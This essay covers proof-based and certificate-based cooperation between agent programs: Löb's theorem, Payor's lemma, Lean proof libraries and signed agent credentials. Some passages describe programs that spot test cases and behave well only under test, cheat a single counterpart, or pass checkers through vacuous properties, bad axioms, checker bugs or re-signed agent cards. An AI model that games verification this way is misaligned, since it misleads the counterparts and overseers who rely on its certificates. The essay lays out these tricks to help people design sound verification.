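Checking a proof is much easier because the checker does not have to settle every case. Each line of a formal proof must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by one of a fixed set of rules, so the checker can go through the lines one by one. If a line fails, the checker rejects the proof, even though the claim may still be true. An honest owner whose program has no known proof gets no certificate, and both sides may end up with 0.

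B's owner is better placed than A to find the proof because, as Chlipala notes, a program's author usually understands it better than its users do. The owner can also change the program to make the proof easier, and Necula and Lee suggest doing this by adding extra safety checks. Suppose B contains a complicated negotiation routine that nobody can analyse. The owner could let the routine recommend a choice, but have B cooperate only if it also receives a valid proof that the counterpart will cooperate. As long as the routine cannot bypass this check, the protection claim follows from the check alone. The cooperation claim is still hard to prove, because the routine may recommend defecting on a program that has *P*.

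Finding a proof by trying every possible text takes far more computation than checking one. A comment on *AI cooperation in practice*, a 2010 forum post about two programs much like DupocBot, estimates that a proof of their cooperation would be about 10,000 symbols long. With only two possible symbols, a search might have to try 2^10000 candidates, a number with more than 3,000 digits. A reply estimates that a home computer could find proofs of length 50, a worldwide effort 100, and a computer the size of the universe 500. Checking a proof of 10,000 symbols should take a fraction of a second.

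Nobody looks for proofs this way in practice, and Necula and Lee's simple prover needed only seconds. But clever searching does not help if the counterpart always defects, according to another comment in the same discussion. There is then no proof of cooperation to find, so a program like DupocBot has to try every candidate before it can defect. An agent that relies on supplied proofs can defect as soon as the counterpart fails to provide one.

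### What the proofs cost in 2026

Two recent projects on cooperating programs use Lean 4, a language for writing programs and mathematical proofs. A small program called the *kernel* checks every proof.

*Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, from a workshop at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, presents a library of nine programs. The researchers proved by hand the outcomes of all 45 possible pairings, including each program against itself. They then built a pipeline that turns a plain-language description of a strategy into a verified theorem about how it plays. The pipeline proved 40 of the 45 outcomes again without human help. This is a high success rate, but the researchers already knew that all 45 theorems had proofs, whereas the owner of a new program would not know whether a proof exists.

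Duclaux and colleagues' later library is much larger, with about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems. The researchers designed the definitions, statements and overall structure, and AI agents wrote most of the code. The work took about two months. The library covers twelve programs and settles 69 of their 78 pairings. The other nine depend on an open question about how long it takes to prove that a search will fail.

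About 96,000 of the lines prove one general fact, roughly that the proof system can confirm its own short proofs using limited resources. Anyone can now reuse that result. The outcomes take about 20,000 lines, or roughly 260 per pairing. At that rate, a thirteenth program would need about 3,300 more lines, since it has to play the other twelve and itself. The number of pairings grows quickly, reaching 5,050 for a library of 100 programs. A proof that covers every counterpart with property *P* avoids this growth, but it is likely to be harder to find than a proof about one pairing.

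A's owner would not have to read all 159,000 lines to trust the results. The kernel checks the proofs, so it doesn't matter that AI agents wrote them. The owner would need to read ten definitions, which determine, for example, how to measure a proof's length and what a program does when it runs. The owner would also have to trust the kernel, Lean's three standard axioms and an existing library of mathematical logic.

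The project also found an error in the literature. Critch and colleagues had described a program, DIMCID, that defects if it finds a proof that its own cooperation would imply its counterpart's defection. They stated that it cooperates with CooperateBot, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough search limit, DIMCID defects against every program. An owner who trusted the published description could have sincerely made a false declaration that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot.

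All of these programs are only a few lines long. Duclaux and colleagues say that much work remains to bridge the gap between them and large neural networks.

### What the proof leaves open

Chlipala warns that a proof is only as good as the theorem it proves. He adds that proving a theorem that does not match what people meant may leave them worse off by giving them a false sense of security.

Suppose A accepts any certificate that proves a cooperation claim and a protection claim, and lets B's owner choose *P*. The owner submits DefectBot and chooses a property that no program has. The cooperation claim, "I cooperate with every program that has *P*", is then true because no such program exists, and the protection claim is always true of DefectBot. Both proofs are valid, so A cooperates and gets −1. A can prevent this by also checking that its own program has *P*.

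The definition of what programs do can be wrong in subtler ways. For example, Duclaux and colleagues' definition has no time limit, so it treats a proof search as finished however long it would take. They note that running such a search would be impractical. Suppose B is a DupocBot that searches for a proof by trying every text of up to 10,000 symbols. B's owner might correctly prove under this definition that B cooperates with CooperateBot, but on a real machine B would run out of time. If the game counts that as defection, CooperateBot's owner gets −1 despite the valid proof. A's policy therefore needs to include the time limit in its definition of what a program does.

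B's owner may also try to influence the rules of proof. Appel and Michael's team insist that the recipient must control both the axioms and the statement to be proved, so that an adversary can supply only the proof. If B's owner could add one axiom that contradicts the others, every statement would become provable, and the checker would accept a proof that DefectBot always cooperates.

Another Lean project, *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean*, guards against this with an automatic test that fails if any part of the library relies on an unexpected axiom. The project studies games in which players attest that they intend to cooperate. It states that its proofs must assume the attestation faithfully reflects the player's intent. Similarly, a proof about B's text does not show that B is running that text.

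Finally, the checker may have a bug that lets it accept an invalid proof. Necula and Lee thought their checking method was simple enough that programmers who distrusted the existing checker could easily write their own. A's owner could use two independently written checkers and accept a certificate only if it passes both. Necula argues that sharing one checker among many applications makes the method more reliable. But if many agents rely on the same checker, an owner who finds a bug in it can submit a defecting program and get 3 from each of them until somebody fixes the bug.

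## Certificates that refer to other certificates

B's owner has to choose a property *P* and prove that B cooperates with every program that has it. One option is "has a certificate", because any newcomer could then join by obtaining one. But the certificate would have to prove that its holder cooperates with every program that has a certificate, so the definition of a certificate refers to certificates. A definition can resolve this circularity by quoting its own text. Programs that search for proofs instead rely on theorems about statements that are true if anyone can prove them.

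### Programs that hand each other proofs

Vladimir Slepnev's 2010 post *AI cooperation in practice* describes programs that cooperate after an enormous search for proofs. A commenter suggested avoiding the search by having the programs hand each other proofs. Each program would receive its counterpart's code along with a proof that the counterpart cooperates with anyone whose own proof is good. The commenter called the test for a good proof ChecksOut:

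*ChecksOut(code, proof) is true if "proof" is a valid proof that "code" cooperates whenever it receives a program Q and a proof R for which ChecksOut(Q, R) is true.*

This does not yet define anything, since ChecksOut appears in its own definition. The commenter's fix was to write a test with an extra slot for the text of a test, and then put the test's own text in the slot. The commenter only sketched this. Written out in full, it looks like this:

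```
SeedChecksOut(code, proof, test):
    true if proof is a valid proof of the statement
        "for every Q and R, if test returns true on (Q, R, test),
         then code cooperates when it receives (Q, R)"
    otherwise false

ChecksOut(code, proof):
    return SeedChecksOut(code, proof, the text of SeedChecksOut)
```

SeedChecksOut does not refer to ChecksOut, so the definition is no longer circular. Yet once the slot contains the text of SeedChecksOut, the condition in the quoted statement is the same as "ChecksOut(Q, R) is true". The test also always finishes, because although the statement is about running a test, the checker only reads the proof line by line and never runs anything.

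Suppose A and B both follow this rule, though their code may otherwise differ:

```
ProofPasser(code, proof):
    if ChecksOut(code, proof): cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

A's owner has to prove that A cooperates on every pair that passes ChecksOut. The proof just follows A's code:

1. Suppose A receives a pair (Q, R) for which ChecksOut(Q, R) is true.
2. A's first line tests exactly this, so A takes the first branch.
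3. The first branch is "cooperate".

A can get a proof quickly without knowing B's code in advance because the proof does not refer to B. A's owner writes it once and sends it to every counterpart. B's owner does the same, both proofs pass, and each owner gets 2.

DefectBot cannot pass this test. Its owner would need a proof that DefectBot cooperates on every pair that passes, but DefectBot defects on A and its proof, which are such a pair. The statement is therefore false, and a proof system that proves only true statements cannot prove it. A program that cooperates with every certified agent except A fails for the same reason. An owner also cannot choose a property that no program has, because ChecksOut fixes the property and A has it. An owner who submits a different program against A therefore either passes and gets 2 or fails and gets at most 0, so it is a program equilibrium for both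 owners to submit A and its proof.

A is safe only if its proof reaches B. If A's owner attaches the wrong file, A accepts B's valid proof and cooperates, while B rejects A's file and defects. A's owner then gets −1 even though B is honest.

### Checkers that differ only in wording

Slepnev objected that there are probably many ways to write ChecksOut that differ only in wording, and that programs using different versions would not cooperate. The commenter agreed that this was copy-matching again. The programs would also need compatible proof systems, so the proposal could at best speed up Slepnev's scheme.

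Suppose A uses ChecksOut1 and B uses ChecksOut2, whose text has one extra comment. The last line of B's proof states that B cooperates on every pair that passes ChecksOut2. A's checker accepts only proofs whose last line quotes the text of ChecksOut1, so it rejects B's proof, and A defects. B rejects A's proof for the same reason, and both owners get 0. Improving the proofs would not help, because A does defect on programs with certificates for ChecksOut2, and no sound system can prove that it cooperates with them. Still, this scheme is less restrictive than CliqueBot, since only the checkers have to match.

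The simplest repair is to publish one standard text of ChecksOut. Even if all owners agree on it, they will have two versions as soon as somebody fixes a bug. An owner can bridge the versions with a program that cooperates if either test passes. Such a program has a short proof for version 1 and another for version 2, because each test leads directly to "cooperate". Adding a version works better than adding an entry to CliqueBot's list because other programs don't compare this program's whole text, so those that already accept it continue to do so when its list grows.

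The program has to send both proofs to every counterpart, though, and the checkers have to accept a file if any proof in it passes. Otherwise, a version 1 program could request the version 2 proof and present its own version 1 certificate. The bridging program would accept the certificate and cooperate, but the other program would receive no version 1 proof, defect, and get 3, even though its certificate is true. A program that accepts several versions is also only as safe as the weakest of them.

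Attaching a proof that the two checkers are equivalent would not work, because in the ordinary sense they are not equivalent. B's proof passes one and fails the other. A could remove comments and standardise variable names before comparing texts, which would fix this example, but B would have to do the same or it would still reject A. Any looser kind of equivalence also helps only if both programs' code acts on it. A's decision should depend on whether B will cooperate with A. A program that accepts any proof of that, however B's code is written, is much like DupocBot.

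### Löb's theorem

DupocBot's reasoning is circular when it plays a copy of itself, because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. Both finding no proof and defecting would be just as consistent. Löb's theorem (1955) explains why they cooperate.

Let *S* be a proof system that includes Peano arithmetic, and write □φ for the statement "*S* has a proof of φ". An arrow means "implies". The theorem says:

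*If S proves □φ → φ, then S proves φ.*

*S* proves only true statements, but it usually cannot prove this about itself, so the condition does not hold for every φ. For example, if φ is "1 = 2", then □φ → φ means that *S* never proves "1 = 2", and so that *S* is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

James Payor gives a short proof of Löb's theorem in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023). The proof uses a statement *L* that means "*S* proves that *L* implies φ". The trick that removed the circularity from ChecksOut also makes it possible to write *L*.

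1. *L* → (□*L* → □φ). If *S* proves that *L* implies φ, and also proves *L*, then it proves φ.
2. *L* → □*L*. *L* only claims that a certain proof exists, and *S* can confirm any proof that exists.
3. *L* → □φ, from steps 1 and 2.
4. *L* → φ, from step 3 and the assumption that □φ → φ.
5. *L*. Steps 1 to 4 are a proof in *S* that *L* implies φ, which is just what *L* says.
6. φ, from steps 4 and 5.

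Barasz and colleagues apply the theorem to two FairBots without assuming that their texts match. Write *a* for "A cooperates with B" and *b* for "B cooperates with A". The programs' code implies □*b* → *a* and □*a* → *b*. If *S* proves "*a* and *b*", it proves each separately, so each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates itself. "*a* and *b*" is therefore true if provable, so by Löb's theorem, *S* proves it.

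The two programs can use different proof systems, provided that both systems include a common core that can carry out this argument. In an example from Barasz and colleagues, one FairBot adds to Peano arithmetic the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, and it still cooperates with a FairBot that adds the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But the false axiom makes the first program exploitable. A counterpart that cooperates only if Peano arithmetic contains a contradiction will always defect, yet the first program can prove that this counterpart cooperates.

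Real programs can only search up to some limit, so Critch proved a bounded version of the theorem. Let φ[*k*] be a statement about a number *k*. Suppose *S* proves that, for every *k* above some starting value, φ[*k*] is true if it has a proof of at most *k* symbols. Then φ[*k*] has such a proof for every sufficiently large *k*. For DupocBot, let φ[*k*] be "DupocBot(*k*) cooperates with its own copy". *S* can verify from the code that if φ[*k*] has a proof of at most *k* symbols, DupocBot(*k*) finds it and cooperates. The condition therefore holds, and the two copies cooperate when *k* is large enough.

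How large *k* must be depends on how long a proof *S* needs to confirm another proof. Critch assumed that the confirming proof is at most a constant number of times as long as the original. Duclaux and colleagues replaced this assumption with a weaker bound that they proved, in which the confirming proof's length grows at most like the 16th power of the original's. This bound is enough because the argument only has to confirm proofs much shorter than *k*, but it can allow enormous thresholds for *k*. For example, suppose the argument had to confirm a proof of (log₂ *k*)² symbols, and the confirming proof's length were exactly the 16th power of that. The confirming proof would then have (log₂ *k*)³² symbols, and would fit within the limit only once *k* passed 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. Confirming proofs may be far shorter than the bound allows, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

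A supplied proof can spare DupocBot the search. A commenter in the same thread noted that a program may try shortcuts first without its counterpart having to prove that they work. The counterpart only has to verify that the program will either cooperate or go on to the full search. DupocBot could therefore check the supplied proof first, cooperate if it is valid, and otherwise start searching. The full search has to stay in the code, and DupocBot still has to complete it before defecting. If DupocBot relied on the supplied text alone, the existence of a proof would no longer guarantee that it cooperates, and Löb's theorem would not apply.

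### Payor's lemma

In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023), Critch used a simpler result that Payor had found:

*If S proves □(□x → x) → x, then S proves x.*

The proof needs two basic facts about provability. If *S* proves a statement, it can also prove that the statement is provable. And if *S* proves that one statement implies another, and proves the first, then it proves the second.

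1. *x* → (□*x* → *x*). If *x* is true, anything implies it.
2. □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*), from step 1 and the two facts.
3. □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, by assumption.
4. □*x* → *x*, from steps 2 and 3.
5. □(□*x* → *x*), because *S* has just proved step 4.
6. *x*, from steps 5 and 3.

An argument using Löb's theorem would start at step 4. The lemma assumes more than the theorem does, which lets it avoid a self-referring statement like *L*. Critch counts about 6 lines of logic for this argument, compared with 18 for one that first proves Löb's theorem.

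Critch used the lemma to show how a whole group can cooperate. Let *E* be the statement that everyone in the group cooperates. Each member cooperates if it can prove that a proof of *E* would imply *E*. Together, the members' rules have the form the lemma requires, with *E* in place of *x*, so everyone cooperates. The members can use different proof systems as long as each extends Peano arithmetic.

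Payor's post has several constructions for smaller cases. In the first, A cooperates if it can prove *a* → *b*, and B cooperates if it can prove *a*. This works only if B can verify that A never cooperates for reasons that B cannot see. A can avoid this requirement by trying to prove □*a* → *b* instead, which means "if there is a proof that I cooperate, B cooperates". This is B's rule, so A can prove it from B's code. A then cooperates, and B cooperates too because it can confirm that A found its proof.

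This comes close to what the ChecksOut commenter wanted. B's owner could send A a short proof that only restates B's own rule. The proof depends on what "provable" means, so A and B still have to share enough of a proof system, but unlike a ChecksOut proof, it does not depend on the exact text of anybody's checker.

In the comments under Critch's post, Payor considered an A that cooperates exactly when it can prove □*a* → *b*. This A is safe if *S* proves only true statements. If A cooperates, it has found a proof of □*a* → *b*, and *S* can confirm this, so *S* proves *a*. *S* can confirm that proof too, so it proves □*a*. From □*a* and □*a* → *b*, *S* proves *b*, so B cooperates.

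Another commenter worried that a program might prove that there is no proof of its own cooperation. The statement "if there is a proof that I cooperate, B cooperates" would then be true of any B, even DefectBot. This cannot happen with unlimited proofs, because Löb's theorem prevents *S* from proving that something is unprovable. But *S* can prove that a statement has no proof below a given length, so the worry still applies to real programs.

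One comment sketches a bounded version that deals with it. A searches for proofs of increasing length. At length *i*, it looks for a proof that B cooperates if *a* has a proof of at most *i* + *C* symbols. The constant *C* must cover the extra symbols needed to turn A's successful search into a proof of *a*. If *C* is too small, *a* may have no proof within the limit. The condition can then hold trivially, because its "if" part is false, and A may cooperate with a defector. A's certificate would therefore have to include a proof that *C* is large enough.

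Payor also considered a group that hands the decision to a shared process. The process activates if it can prove that activating will make everyone cooperate, and the members cooperate once they can verify that it has activated. Payor warned that this arrangement can be manipulated if the process does not verify reliably. He noticed that the construction yields the proof of Löb's theorem given above, and concluded that his ideas were closer to Löb's than he had thought.

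Payor's lemma may still have an advantage over Löb's theorem for agents that nobody can prove much about. According to the LessWrong page *Payor's Lemma*, it might extend to probabilities in a way that Löb's theorem does not. If so, an agent could act on strong evidence about its counterpart instead of a proof.

### Proving that a search will fail

In all these cases, programs cooperate because a search succeeds. CupodBot instead cooperates because a search fails, and DupocBot defects only if its search fails. To give A a certificate of either behaviour, B's owner has to prove that the search fails, and that proof may be longer than any proof the search would examine.

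Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program that contradicts itself, AntiBot:

```
AntiBot(k)(counterpart):
    if some text of at most k symbols is a valid proof
       that AntiBot(k) defects on AntiBot(k): cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

If AntiBot, playing a copy of itself, found a proof of at most *k* symbols that the copy defects, both would cooperate and the proof would be wrong. The proof system is sound, so the search fails and AntiBot defects. If every failed search had a proof of failure short enough to fit within the search's own limit, there would be a proof of at most *k* symbols that AntiBot defects. AntiBot would then have found that proof and cooperated, which is a contradiction, so some failed searches have no proof of failure that short.

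DupocBot's defection on CupodBot is a less contrived case. DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot looks for a proof that DupocBot defects. In Duclaux and colleagues' system, the symbols for "cooperate" and "defect" are interchangeable, so swapping them throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap also exchanges the two bots, so it turns a proof that CupodBot cooperates into a proof that DupocBot defects, and vice versa. The two searches therefore succeed or fail together. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though DupocBot had found a proof that it cooperates, which soundness rules out, so both fail. CupodBot's owner could truthfully declare that it cooperates with DupocBot, but the declaration has no proof of at most *k* symbols.

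This symmetry is not always available. CupodTrollBot cooperates with everyone except CupodBot, but it decides who is CupodBot by searching for a proof:

```
CupodTrollBot(k)(counterpart):
    if some text of at most k symbols is a valid proof
       that the counterpart is exactly CupodBot(k): defect
    otherwise: cooperate
```

DupocBot is not CupodBot, so the search fails and CupodTrollBot cooperates with it. DupocBot will cooperate back only if it can prove, within *k* symbols, that CupodTrollBot's search of up to *k* symbols fails, and nobody knows whether it can. Each owner gets 2 if it can; otherwise CupodTrollBot's owner gets −1 and DupocBot's owner gets 3.

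The answer depends on how long a proof *S* needs to show that it has no short contradictions. If *S* had a contradiction, a proof slightly longer than the contradiction could establish any statement, including that DupocBot is CupodBot. A proof that CupodTrollBot's search fails therefore also shows that *S* has no contradiction of up to nearly *k* symbols. For any particular *n*, *S* can prove that it has no contradiction of at most *n* symbols, because there are only finitely many texts to check. The logicians Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that this proof needs at least *n*^ε symbols, for some ε above zero. According to Duclaux and colleagues, it is not known whether about *n* symbols are enough.

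B's owner can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the program. CupodTrollBot could simply compare its counterpart's text with CupodBot's. *S* can verify this comparison step by step, so for large *k* DupocBot would find a proof that CupodTrollBot cooperates. CupodBot cannot be changed this way, because its whole rule is to cooperate when a search fails.

Supplied proofs also help because A can check much longer proofs than it could find by searching. Suppose B's search stops at 10,000 symbols and the shortest proof that this search fails has a million. A search with B's limit would never find that proof, but A can check it if B's owner sends it. If both programs have to prove that the other's search fails, this works in only one direction, because each program's limit would have to be larger than the other's.

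### PrudentBot and the need for a stronger logic

PrudentBot wants a proof of failure from nearly everyone it cooperates with. In Barasz and colleagues' full definition, it makes its two checks in different proof systems:

```
PrudentBot(counterpart):
    if Peano arithmetic proves that the counterpart
           cooperates with PrudentBot,
       and PA+1 proves that the counterpart
           defects on DefectBot: cooperate
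    otherwise: defect
```

PA+1 is Peano arithmetic with the added axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

Suppose the counterpart is FairBot. It defects on DefectBot because Peano arithmetic has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But Peano arithmetic cannot prove this itself, since an inconsistent system would have a proof of everything, so it would first have to prove its own consistency. In PA+1, the argument is short:

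1. Peano arithmetic proves that DefectBot defects, because the program does nothing else.
2. If Peano arithmetic also proved that DefectBot cooperates, it would be inconsistent.
3. By the added axiom it is consistent, so FairBot finds no proof and defects.

The same argument shows that PrudentBot defects on DefectBot, so PrudentBot passes its own second check. Each copy then cooperates if it can prove that the other does, and by Löb's theorem both cooperate. If both checks used plain Peano arithmetic, PrudentBot would defect on its own copy, although an agent that trusts both Peano arithmetic and PA+1 would hardly expect the choice between them to matter. This may be an example of what *Comparing Payor & Löb*, a 2025 forum post, criticizes when it says that Löb-based cooperation is very sensitive to the strength of the agents' proof systems.

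Duclaux and colleagues built a bounded PrudentBot that makes both checks in the same system with the same limit *k*. Whether it cooperates with DupocBot or with its own copy depends on the open question about short contradictions. Each owner gets 2 if the proofs of failure fit within *k* symbols and 0 otherwise. In 2010, commenters in Slepnev's thread ran into the same difficulty with a program that first tried to exploit its counterpart and then to cooperate. The second step required a proof that the first had failed. They suggested giving the second search a larger limit, though one wondered whether it might have to be exponentially larger.

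An agent that checks supplied proofs can use the stronger logic instead. A's owner could let A accept proofs that assume the consistency of B's proof system. B's owner could then prove in a few lines that B defects on DefectBot, whatever B's search limit is. This adds an axiom to A's trusted base, but A already relies on B's proof system whenever it trusts B to recognise cooperators correctly.

Gödel's theorem implies that two consistent systems cannot each prove the other consistent. If A's strongest system proves that B's is consistent, B's system cannot prove the same about A's, and B may be unable to verify a claim that depends on a failed search in A's strongest system. PrudentBot avoids this problem with its own copy because it uses plain Peano arithmetic (PA) and PA+1 for different purposes. It defects on DefectBot as soon as its search in PA fails, so the copy never has to prove anything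 about a failed search in PA+1.

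## Signed statements and the bodies that issue them

So far, researchers have proved results about cooperation only for programs a few lines long. If B runs on a large neural network, its owner will probably have no proof to send. The owner can instead use a *certifier*, a third party that examines an agent and signs a statement about it. A then has to check that the statement is genuine, which is easy with cryptography, and that the certifier had good grounds for it, which is much harder.

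### How A checks a signature

A *signed statement* binds a claim to a cryptographic key. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. For example, in RSA, one of the oldest signature methods, a certifier could have the public key (33, 3) and the private key 7. To sign the number 4, it computes 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. Anyone can check this signature by computing 16³ = 4,096 and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, the original number. If somebody has changed the message to 5, the numbers don't match. An attacker could work out this private key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, so real keys use numbers of 600 digits or more. To sign a whole document, the certifier first computes its *digest*, a fixed-length number that in practice changes whenever a single character does, and then signs the digest.

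*Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2024) describes a general format for such statements, developed at W3C, the web standards body. An *issuer* makes claims about a *subject*, and can add an expiry date and a way to check whether the claims still stand. For B's certificate, the certifier is the issuer and B is the subject. B's owner presents the statement to A, the *verifier*.

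A's owner cannot collect the public key of every certifier in the world. The usual solution is to install a few *root* keys and let their holders vouch for others. A root might sign "this key belongs to certifier C, which may certify cooperation schemes", and C then signs the statement about B. A checks the result in this order:

1. Put the statement into a standard form, so that differences in spacing or field order don't matter, and compute its digest.
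2. Follow the chain of keys from C to an accepted root. Check the signature on each link, and check that the link allows its holder to certify this kind of claim.
3. Check C's signature on the statement itself.
4. Check that neither the statement nor any key in the chain has expired.
5. Check that nobody has *revoked* them, meaning withdrawn them early.
6. Check that the subject really is B.
7. Decide whether the claim, if true, is a good enough reason to cooperate.

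Step 6 depends on how the statement identifies B. If it contains the digest of B's code, A computes the digest of the code it received and compares the two. Any update to B, even a new comment, then requires a new certificate. If the statement contains B's public key instead, A sends B a fresh random number to sign, because anybody can copy a certificate but only the holder of the private key can produce that signature. The certificate then stays valid when B is updated, but it would also stay valid if the owner replaced B with DefectBot after the inspection. A digest is safer, as long as B really runs the code it shows. Evidence for that usually comes from a hardware maker, which is then a certifier too.

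Revocation is necessary because a certifier may discover that it made a mistake, or a thief may copy its private key. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) describes two methods. Verifiers can look up a certificate's status before each decision, or the issuer can notify subscribers when it revokes one. If a lookup gets no answer, A must act without knowing whether B's certificate is still valid. Defecting loses the payoff of 2 that A could have had from an honest B, but cooperating lets an attacker who can block the lookup go on using a revoked certificate.

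### What the certifier must have done

Sporny and colleagues warn that a credential can pass verification and still contain false claims. C's signature on "B honours scheme *s*" looks the same whether C studied B's code for a month or took payment from B's owner without checking the code.

C could read the code, which works for programs as short as DupocBot. It could also run tests. If B wrongly defects on 1% of the counterparts with property *P*, and C tests it against 300 of them chosen at random, the chance that C sees no failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. This assumes that B treats test counterparts like any others. The attempts to test for "nice" programs failed partly because a program can recognise an obvious test case and behave well towards it. A program that cheats only A will also pass every test in which A doesn't take part.

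Finally, C could check a formal proof. This gives the strongest result, but A could usually check the same proof itself in a fraction of a second. C's signature is still useful if A lacks a checker for that proof system, or if B's owner will show the code to C but not to A. A then has to add C's honesty and C's key to its trusted base.

A certificate should therefore state what the certifier did as well as what it concluded. Sharif has a similar requirement, that every signed assertion must state clearly what it covers. He also points out that a dishonest operator can sign false statements and the signatures will still be valid.

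### Proofs that use signed facts

*Proof-Carrying Authentication* (Appel and Felten, 1999) combines signatures with formal proofs. A person requesting access sends the server signed statements and a proof that these statements justify access under the server's own rules. The server only has to check the proof. Appel and Felten left the requester to find it because their logic is too expressive for any procedure to decide in every case whether a proof exists.

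A signature by key *K* on a claim proves only "*K* says the claim". To get from there to the claim itself, the server needs a rule about whom it trusts on what. A could use the same method. Suppose A's owner trusts a registry R to name certifiers, and trusts those certifiers about scheme *s*. B's owner sends two signed statements and this proof:

1. R says that *K* is the key of a certifier for *s*. (R's signature)
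2. *K* is the key of a certifier for *s*. (A's rule about R)
3. *K* says that the program with digest *d* honours *s*. (*K*'s signature)
4. The program with digest *d* honours *s*. (A's rule about certifiers, with step 2)
5. Every program that honours *s* cooperates with all programs that have *P*, and never cooperates with a defector. (a theorem about *s*)
6. B has digest *d* and A has *P*, so B will cooperate with A. (steps 4 and 5)

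Steps 1 and 3 depend on cryptography, steps 2 and 4 on trust, and steps 5 and 6 on mathematics. The certifier only has to show that B is an instance of *s*, and everyone who accepts *s* can reuse the theorem. But if the certifier was wrong about B, A gets −1 even though the proof is valid.

Appel and Felten expressed several existing certificate systems, including X.509, the format that websites use, as rules within their logic. An agent could therefore accept certificates in many formats with a single checker, as long as each holder supplies a proof that connects its certificate to the agent's rules. But no proof can make the agent trust a certifier if its rules give no basis for that trust. Revocation needs special treatment because a proof built from yesterday's signatures remains valid today. The agent can require one more signed statement, such as "this certificate was still good at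 noon", and reject that statement once it is more than an hour old.

### What agents can sign in 2026

In April 2025, Google launched the A2A protocol, a standard for communication between agents. The first stable version, released in March 2026, added signed *agent cards*, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now oversees the protocol. A card is a file in which an agent's provider describes the agent to others. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists its fields: a name and description, the provider, the version, the network addresses, the accepted types of input and output, the login requirements, the technical capabilities and the agent's skills. None of these fields describes how the agent will treat its counterparts.

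The provider could write "I cooperate with programs that cooperate with me" in the free-text description and sign the card. This would be little better than the friendly strings in the tournaments, except that readers would know who was responsible for the claim. The skills field doesn't help either. Ghumare (2026) notes in *A2A v1.0* that a skill consists of names, tags and examples with no defined meaning, so a client has to guess whether it fits a task.

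Signing a card is optional. Ghumare describes an attack in which an impostor copies a trusted card and changes only the address where clients send their work. A signature exposes the change if the client accepts only the original provider's key. But the signature may come with a link to the key that verifies it, so the impostor can sign the altered card and link to their own key. Ghumare notes that signing protects the card's integrity but doesn't establish its owner's identity, so the client has to decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

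A2A also assumes that agents cannot see each other's internal state, plans or tools. DupocBot would have nothing to analyse in such a setting, and a signed statement might be A's only evidence about B.

W3C's credentials are much more flexible. Their data model has no property for a cooperation policy either, but anyone may publish new properties without asking permission. Sporny and colleagues give the example of adding a person's favourite food. The model also allows issuers to make claims about themselves, so B's owner could sign the declaration without a certifier. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Overview* (2025) reports that all but two of the documents that define the credentials had become official web standards by May 2025.

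The data model leaves each verifier to decide which issuers to trust, and warns against delegating trust as broadly as the certificate authority system for websites does. A newer specification lets an organisation publish which parties it recognises for a particular job. *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.1* (Alkhraishi, Andrieu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an issuer recognised to assess conformance to a specific standard. A registry could use this specification to name the certifiers for scheme *s*.

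The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, has received several dozen proposals on agent identity and delegation, according to *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026). Sweeney's proposal, like Sharif's, is an individual draft. Anyone can submit such a draft, which expires after six months and does not imply IETF endorsement. Most of this work concerns what an agent is *allowed* to do. For example, *AuthZ Sharing for Agents* (2026), another individual draft, uses W3C credentials to carry permissions from one organisation to another.

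Sharif proposes an "agent passport", which contains the agent's name, version and public key, the issuer, the person or organisation the agent acts for, an expiry date and a trust level from L0 to L4. An agent at L3 has passed an automated security scan, and one at L4 has also passed a manual security audit. Neither check covers cooperation, so DefectBot, which has no significant security flaws, could presumably reach L4.

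*Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions* (Mih, 2026), also an individual draft, comes closest to a signed policy. When one organisation's agent asks another's to do something, the second agent signs a record of whether it complied. The record includes a digest of the complete set of rules the agent applied and the result for every rule, so the agent cannot later claim that other rules were in force or leave out an unfavourable result. But the digest doesn't reveal the rules to someone who lacks the text, and the record covers a single request, without committing the agent to any rules for the next one.

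| Document | Standing | What the signature covers | Place for a cooperation policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A specification | Stable since March 2026 | The agent's description of itself | No field, but allows extensions |
| W3C data model | Web standard since 2025 | Any claim about any subject | No field, but allows new properties |
| Sharif | Individual draft | Identity, key and trust level | No field |
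| Mih | Individual draft | One request and the response | Only a digest of the rules applied |

Few agents currently sign anything. In April 2026, Sharif surveyed more than 1,900 servers that offer tools to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. He found that 99.4% had neither cryptographic identity checks nor message signing. Sharif is affiliated with a security company and promotes a remedy, but even a much lower figure would mean that certificates of cooperation have little existing infrastructure to use.

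### A credential for "honours scheme *s*"

Because W3C's format is open to new properties, a certifier could issue something like the following today. The sketch leaves out the web addresses and the signature:

```
{
  "type": ["VerifiableCredential", "CooperationCredential"],
  "issuer": "certifier C",
  "validFrom": "2026-12-07T00:00:00Z",
  "validUntil": "2026-12-14T00:00:00Z",
  "credentialSubject": {
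    "id": "agent B",
    "programDigest": "digest of B's code",
    "honoursScheme": {
      "definition": "digest of the exact text defining s",
      "searchLimit": 1000000,
      "cooperatesWith": "digest of the definition of P",
      "neverCooperatesWith": "programs that defect on B"
    }
  },
  "evidence": {
    "method": "checked a formal proof",
    "checker": "digest of the proof checker"
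  },
  "credentialStatus": "where to look up revocation"
}
```

The certifier refers to the scheme by a digest because the same name may cover several different programs, and somebody could edit a definition after the certifier signs. The statement includes the search limit because DupocBot's behaviour depends on it. The "evidence" entry shows A what the certifier did. If the certifier had written "ran 300 tests" instead, A could apply a stricter standard.

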